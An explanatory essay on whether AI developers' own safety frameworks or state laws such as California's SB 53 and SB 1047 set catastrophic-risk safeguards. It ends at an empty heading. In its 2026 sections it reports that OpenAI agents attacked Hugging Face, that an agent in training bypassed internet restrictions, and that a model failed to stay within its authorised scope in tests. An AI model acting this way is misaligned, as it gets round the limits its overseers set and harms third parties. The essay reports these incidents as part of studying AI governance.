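# Was the Division of Labour in AI Safety Temporary? Developers, States and Catastrophic Risk

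## What the split is, and two explanations of it

Rules that protect people from harm by artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from states and the companies that build AI systems. From about 2023 the two divided the work. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote most of the rules against disasters that had not yet happened, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, while legislatures wrote most of the rules against harms that people were already suffering, such as discrimination by automated hiring systems and sexual images faked with AI. Then, between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and several American states passed binding laws for the most capable models. The companies may have been standing in until these laws arrived, or the laws may have required them to continue what they had already chosen to do.

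A safeguard is a rule, test, limit or procedure meant to prevent or reduce a harm from AI. Its producer is whoever decides its content, even if someone else pays for or enforces it. For example, an inspector who holds a factory to its own safety manual enforces the manual but did not produce it.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the dangers the law covers: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, major crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits autonomously, and a model that evades its developers' control. Present harm is what AI systems already cause.

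The line between the two is blurry in places. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, so a cyberattack can fall on either side depending on its size. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons.

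### One safeguard of each kind

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules for its own models. Its chief executive explained the policy to governments at a summit in Britain that November, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023). If a model becomes useful in practice for catastrophic misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company will not deploy it until security is strong enough to stop anyone short of a state from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The deployed version must also never give out the dangerous information, even when world experts try to extract it. Anthropic chose which danger the rule covers, the level at which it takes effect and the response.

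Colorado's SB 205, enacted in 2024, is a safeguard against a present harm. It places duties on companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so that the systems do not discriminate. The legislature picked the harm and wrote the duties that companies would have to meet, though by October 2025 lawmakers had postponed the law's start.

The pattern was less clear before 2023. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, but it was worried about fake news and spam more than mass casualties. California and Texas passed early laws on deepfakes the same year. Developers' work on catastrophic risk grew quickly after Anthropic published its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar safety frameworks, documents in which a developer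 says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. They add that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legally required.

### What state legislatures worked on

MultiState, a firm that tracks American state legislation, followed 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. About a dozen, or about 1%, were AI safety bills of the SB 53 type, which address catastrophic risk. They were introduced in nine states. Another 33 were broad consumer-protection bills like Colorado's, and 320, or nearly 30%, dealt with a single present harm, deepfakes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives no counts but also reports that only a few of the many AI bills addressed catastrophic risk, and that SB 53 was the first of those few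 to become law.

The count of bills shows a real imbalance in legislators' attention, but that imbalance does not carry over neatly into the laws they passed. The count gives a narrow deepfake bill the same weight as a statute for the whole frontier industry. MultiState had expected broad consumer-protection bills to dominate 2025, but they made little progress, while the much rarer safety bills produced a landmark law.

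Part of the reason for the split is probably that some harms were more visible than others. Deepfakes had victims who could testify. But Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that anyone who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app, and that it was hard to persuade most policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach.

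### The temporary-phase view

On the temporary-phase view, developers led on catastrophic risk only until legislation caught up. One argument for this view is that in 2023 nobody could say when a model would acquire a particular dangerous skill. Amodei compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of sprouting a rocket boost. The people best placed to look for such skills worked at the companies that trained the models, and a company can rewrite a policy far faster than a legislature can pass a law. Amodei adds in his 2026 essay that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

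So the companies went first and found out which tests and limits were workable. A legislature could then write the ones that worked into law, extend them to firms that had refused them, and attach penalties. Other industries have followed this route. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of aviation, where airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices through industry associations and the federal regulator later based its rules on them.

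Several people who designed or promoted company policies said something close to this at the time. Amodei told the 2023 summit that such policies were a "prototype" for regulation and no substitute for it, and that governments should turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* repeated the claim and argued that rules must be enforceable because society will want assurance that companies keep their promises. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* in October 2023 that some developers would probably never sign up to voluntary policies, that oversight would be weak, and that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer. He supported the policies anyway because he thought they made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have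 had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely.

Yet none of these writers says that the division of labour was a phase and that the laws of 2024 to 2026 ended it; that claim is a reconstruction. In 2023 they offered a plan and a hope. Anthropic had an interest in the plan, since a company whose policy becomes the prototype for a law can expect a law it is able to live with. Their later statements suggest that the handover is unfinished. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy in February, complained that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly". Amodei's June essay implies that the phase is real but has not yet ended. He treats the transparency laws that his company supported as right for an earlier stage, and now wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government with the power to block a model's release.

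Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, had allowed for both outcomes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of February 2026, he recalls hoping that company practice would serve as a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and thinking that it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak.

### The ratification view

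The rival explanation, the ratification view, is that the new laws mostly made developers' existing practice compulsory and left its content to them. On this view, large developers tolerate or even endorse a bill that requires what they already do, because complying takes little extra work. If a bill requires more, it meets organised opposition and either fails or loses the extra requirements before it passes. As a result, the developers have in effect written most of what becomes law.

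The best evidence comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that covers the period up to June 2026. It compares nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European code of practice, a set of commitments that leading companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a legislative proposal by Anthropic. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while the more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Individual provisions followed the same pattern. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill in the comparison contains that requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models, but the signed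 version omits that ban.

This is a strong pattern in a small sample. Only three of the six state bills had become law, and one of those, Illinois's SB 315, kept a firm requirement for outside evaluation that California and New York had dropped. CSIS also explains its finding differently, as a "coevolution" of governments and companies in which the same firms, academics and campaigners worked on several texts at once between late 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Some of the content also came from a government, since most of the state bills take their compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model) from President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

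Other sources come close to the ratification view. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow. Anthropic, explaining how it would comply with the law, praised SB 53 for formalising what responsible laboratories do voluntarily while preserving flexibility in how they do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes nearly the same observation as a criticism, objecting that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to verify that they keep them. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told reporters that it moves away from liability and toward transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

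The full thesis, that developers still decide the substance, is again a reconstruction. Brookings in particular would object to it, because the same article says that SB 53 turns a patchwork of self-regulation into a statutory system with concrete duties and penalties. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about where the content came from and the second is about what happens to a company that ignores it.

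A California State Assembly analysis presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of an expert working group that the governor convened after vetoing SB 1047. If the experts reached their recommendations independently, the bill's resemblance to company practice could reflect agreement rather than copying. But Anthropic's endorsement of the bill describes the group's members as "academics and industry experts", so they were at best partly independent of industry.

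### Why the dates do not settle it

The binding frontier rules of the United States and the European Union came in this order:

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- June 2024: the European Union enacts its AI Act, in force from 1 August 2024.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, in effect from 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
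- First half of 2026: Illinois approves SB 315.

Most of these rules came well after the first company frameworks. Both views predict that sequence, so it doesn't show that the state is catching up. A law that follows a practice may replace the practice or copy it. Suppose two legislatures act on the same day. One bans the release of any model that fails a test designed by a public agency, and the other orders each developer to publish its own test and abide by it. The state produces the safeguard under the first law, while the developer still produces it under the second, although the state can now punish a breach.

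The sequence is also less clear than it looks, because the executive order came only about a month after Anthropic's policy. That was too soon for companies to have built up practices for the state to take over or ratify.

### Four questions for each case

What can separate the two views is the content of each rule, and four questions bring it out.

| Question | Temporary-phase view predicts | Ratification view predicts |
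|---|---|---|
| Who practised the duty first? | Developers at the start; states add new duties as they learn | Developers, for nearly every duty that survives into law |
| Who sets the threshold? | The state, or a body it appoints | The developer |
| Who checks compliance, and at what penalty? | A regulator or independent auditor, with penalties large enough to change conduct | Mostly the developer itself, with modest penalties |
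| Can the developer weaken the duty alone? | No, only a legislature or regulator can | Yes, by rewriting its own document |

The answer to the first question is least informative when it is "developers", because both views predict that companies went first on the early duties. A duty that no company had practised is more informative, because if it becomes law, that is harder to explain as ratification.

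The threshold in the second question is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A law can set other numbers, such as a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a definition of catastrophe as 50 deaths, and still leave the developer to decide which test result shows that a model could cause such a catastrophe. CSIS reports that many of the texts it compared require developers to define their own risk thresholds.

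The clearest sign of a handover of checking would be an independent audit, in which an outside body with access to the evidence examines a developer's safety claims. Without one, a state depends on information that leaks out. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects SB 53's enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

The baseline for the fourth question is a purely voluntary policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions may have strengthened the policy, but the company made all of them on its own authority. Anthropic argues that SB 53 changes this, since commitments can no longer be "abandoned quietly". But a law could prevent that and still let a company abandon a commitment publicly.

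The four questions can have different answers. The second and fourth bear most directly on the dispute, because the producer of a safeguard is whoever decides its content. A company that writes its own rule is still the rule's author, even if it faces a heavy fine for breaking it. A defender of the temporary-phase view can reply that companies write differently once a court may read the result, so enforcement eventually affects the content too. That is plausible, but the effect could be to make the writing either more or less informative. Brookings asks whether the reports that SB 53 requires will contain meaningful information or drift toward boilerplate.

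## Developers' own safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required these documents. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for the later rules in California, New York and the European Union, so any vagueness in the frameworks could have carried over into those rules.

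The companies describe much the same procedure in different terms. Each names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against the threshold, attaches safeguards, and decides whether to go ahead with training or release.

### From a named danger to a decision

Most developers watch for two to four kinds of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared the frameworks of 12 companies for the research group SaferAI. Only Google DeepMind's covered all four dangers on the paper's list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. OpenAI selects categories of harm that it judges plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Cohere, a smaller company, excludes nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because, it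 says, research on them is still immature.

OpenAI uses two levels for its capability thresholds, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes each threshold in a short paragraph. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

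Testing for such an ability is difficult because a model that fails a simple test may pass once someone gives it better instructions or tools. The developer has to get the most out of the model, as a determined attacker would. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework describes several ways of doing this, but five of the 12 companies scored zero on this criterion. Developers also choose how often to test. Anthropic's first policy required a round of testing every three months. After a year, Anthropic disclosed that one round had finished three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one led to rushed work.

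Anthropic's safeguards for the weapons threshold include classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The company also restricts access, pays people who find ways round the protections, and secures the model's weights. It commits to keeping these measures at least as strong as they are now. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for its High level without committing to them, and that Google DeepMind lists measures that its response "may include".

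Each company's own leaders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The leadership can decide without the group, although a board committee can reverse the decision. Outsiders may comment in some cases, but none of the three frameworks gives them a veto.

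### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much judgement one of these rules can involve. The worry is that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically and automation was a likely reason.

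A dramatic acceleration means doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which multiplies the scale by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the input does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

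To conclude that the threshold has been met, Anthropic must observe or expect this doubled rate, compared both with what it would otherwise have predicted and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also find it plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, so that progress is likely to accelerate further. No fixed test determines whether these conditions are met, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it excluded the case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady.

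Once models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, carry out ambitious security research, and find more ways round its safeguards than participants in its public bounty programme can. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that access to the model would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even from a team backed by a leading state or from the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers do not.

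Anthropic also grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met its goal of outdoing the bounty hunters. It compared its own automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). A day earlier, its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had placed that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers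 a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, so a finding about expected models may not trigger a review.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just provided a partial check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, and concluded on 5 November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. That is close to the doubling in the threshold, but METR's baseline was the previous year, which differs from the threshold's. METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic chose how much of the evidence to publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others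 go faster.

### How good the frameworks were

Stelling and colleagues assessed what the 12 frameworks commit companies to. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four headings of equal weight. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving lower marks for wording such as "we may consider" than for a firm promise. Two researchers scored the texts and two others checked the results for consistency.

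The table shows their results for the three frameworks described above. The last column combines the best score any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
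| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, with 8%. Low scores against a standard borrowed from nuclear power are unsurprising in such a young industry. The last column is more awkward for the companies, because it shows that a developer making every promise already made by at least one of the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median.

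No company scored above 10% on looking for dangers outside the categories it had already chosen, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They did better on having a defined procedure for the final decision, with 10 of the 12 scoring at least 50%. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since partly done so. The study scored its policy of May 2025, whereas version 3.4 leaves outside reviewers free to publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information.

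The scores measure what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which summarises a model's tests and limits, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scale also reflects SaferAI's view of good practice, and the group had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other rankings differ. Stelling and colleagues put Google DeepMind and Meta almost level, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

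Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both loosened some of the wording. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI research accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0 it removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". The new version also let the company justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they acknowledge that the companies' internal practices may have stayed the same.

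The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) counted 12 companies with safety frameworks, but those companies had promised very different things. A law that required developers to have a framework and follow it, without specifying its contents, would bind Cohere to much less than Anthropic.

### How far governments had prompted the companies

Developers began with some government involvement. In July 2023, two months before the first framework, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* reported that the companies agreed to prioritise research on AI's risks to society and to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses. They also promised to pay attention to whether models could copy themselves.

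Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for that last danger. An outside research group had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for the relevant ability before its release in March 2023, so developers and evaluators were considering the danger before the White House took it up. The order of events therefore doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from the government. Anthropic also kept control of the rule, and in October 2024 it replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that led to further tests rather than automatically to stronger safeguards.

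Critics at the time doubted that the government had contributed much of the content. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop the test used to grade them. The linguist Emily Bender suggested that the commitments were vague because that was all the companies would accept. She thought the attention to self-replication came from hype about AI. She also thought the government should regulate companies instead of compromising with them.

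Governments had more effect on how many companies adopted frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit of May 2024, but the other nine companies in SaferAI's study published theirs after governments had brokered a commitment at the summit to do so. This gives some support to the view that the division of labour was temporary, since states were already pressing slower companies to adopt frameworks before they had the power to require them. The pressure did little to change who produced the safeguards, because each company still wrote its own thresholds.

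### A weaker pledge under the new laws

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after California's SB 53 did. It dropped the pledge, made in earlier versions, that the company would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

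Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a rival with weak safeguards is about to build an equally capable model, so Anthropic may then continue. It may also choose to pause, as it clarified in April.

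The argument has some force, but every developer can use it. Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures its risk against its competitors' risk, all of them can lower their standards together. Anthropic has added a partial check. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must explain the comparison, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. However, both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

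Reactions to the new version were mixed. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow, though it left open whether the change would do more good than harm. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, with explaining its reasons at length. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the change in a list of its retreats. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

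Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Calvin objects that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. A developer can therefore meet its legal duty with one document and keep its more ambitious promises in another, which it is freer to change.

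### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Developers also paused some training and testing in 2026, which the new laws do not seem to have required. OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

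OpenAI stopped more work in September, pausing training of its top models after an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026).

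The companies announced the pauses as their own decisions. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration had encouraged developers to police themselves, so a federal authority probably did not order the pauses. The incidents put pressure on the companies, but OpenAI decided which training to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart.

Both companies also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by late November. They could notice broken promises that would otherwise stay hidden from outsiders.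 But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

His essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei insists that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models, although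 Mythos 5.2 had come out only three weeks earlier.

This restraint was probably a real sacrifice. Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a typical lead. Mowshowitz, writing before the November delay, accepts that Anthropic's earlier acts of restraint were significant sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even the new steps fall far short. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. No developer can arrange that by itself.

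Anthropic gave up a duty to stop in February but still chose to wait in November. It was free to do both because it set the standard and judged whether it had met it. The February change is strong evidence that a developer could still weaken an important safeguard on its own after SB 53 took effect. The November delay shows that developers can be stricter than the law requires, which also means that the law did not set the limit.

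A defender of the temporary-phase view can still point out that Anthropic dropped its pledge because its rivals might not follow. A rule that bound every developer would largely remove that problem, at least within one country. Anthropic also concludes that third parties should decide which arguments for safety are adequate. Mathur reports that in November Amodei, who had already called for a power to block releases, called for it to cover training as well. These are good reasons for states to take over, but states had not done so by the end of November.

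Until they do, outsiders can do little to check what a company tells them about its restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date for pretraining, and that only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough to begin. The blogger still believes the company postponed something. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, and outsiders' best assurance that the delay was real came from the legal risk, under securities law, of making a false statement to investors.

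## Early attempts at state-written rules: Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

States' first rules on catastrophic risk came at about the same time as the companies' own, so states were not simply slow. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 41 days after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a framework. Ten months later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which went well beyond what most companies had promised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order the following January.

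### What companies had to report under the order

An executive order cannot create new powers over private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that manufacturers of military equipment and security software were building AI models into their products. The government therefore needed to know how reliable the models were, how well companies protected them, and whether an enemy could use them to develop weapons.

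Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that might be good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour. The order named four subjects for this testing: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

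Section 4.2 required companies to disclose tests but not to run any. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was due to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies reported whatever tests they had already run on the four subjects, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to send. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, told the press that officials wanted to know AI systems were safe before the public got them, according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). But section 4.2 gave officials no power to halt training or block a release based on what they learned.

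### The 10^26 threshold

Officials used the amount of training computation to identify powerful models before anyone knew what the models could do. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A computing cluster counted as very large if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days.

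Section 4.2 does not explain why the threshold for models was set at 10^26. It applied more to future models than to existing ones. Commerce estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. The order required Commerce to keep the figure up to date, but the department proposed to leave it unchanged.

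The executive order's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted the order, because SB 1047 and later SB 53 used it too. The threshold was the state's own contribution, since the companies' frameworks defined their thresholds by dangerous abilities, but it determined only which models a rule covers.

### From survey to revocation

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. By the order's first anniversary, companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department had by then proposed requiring quarterly reports that would include any large training run planned for the next six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer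 follow-up questions, and the law firm Hinckley Allen warned that failure to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties. The reports were confidential, so outsiders could not have used them to check companies' public claims.

The Commerce Department presented the measures as building on the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023. The order fits the ratification view to the extent that it made companies share the results of work they had already agreed to do. NIST's guidance could have changed this by giving a public agency influence over the tests themselves.

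Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda and gives no reason specific to AI. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the instruction to use it on AI developers had lasted less than 15 months. A new president could end the duty without asking Congress, even though no developer could have weakened it alone.

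### What SB 1047 would have required

A state law would have been harder to undo than an executive order. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and it passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or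 from crimes a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install suitable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

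Developers would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping both a model's training and every copy of it under their control. This duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. Each developer would have set the conditions for using the shutdown in its own protocol.

From 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The public would have seen a redacted audit report, and the state's attorney general could have demanded the full version. The bill would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

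The bill also covered operators of large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, establish how it was paying and what it wanted the computing power for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also have issued injunctions and awarded damages.

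Under SB 1047, the developer would have written the protocol, but a court could have found it inadequate. In judging reasonable care, the court would have considered, among other factors, how the protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. Company practice would therefore have influenced the legal standard, though the comparison alone could not have settled a case.

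### What the amendments removed

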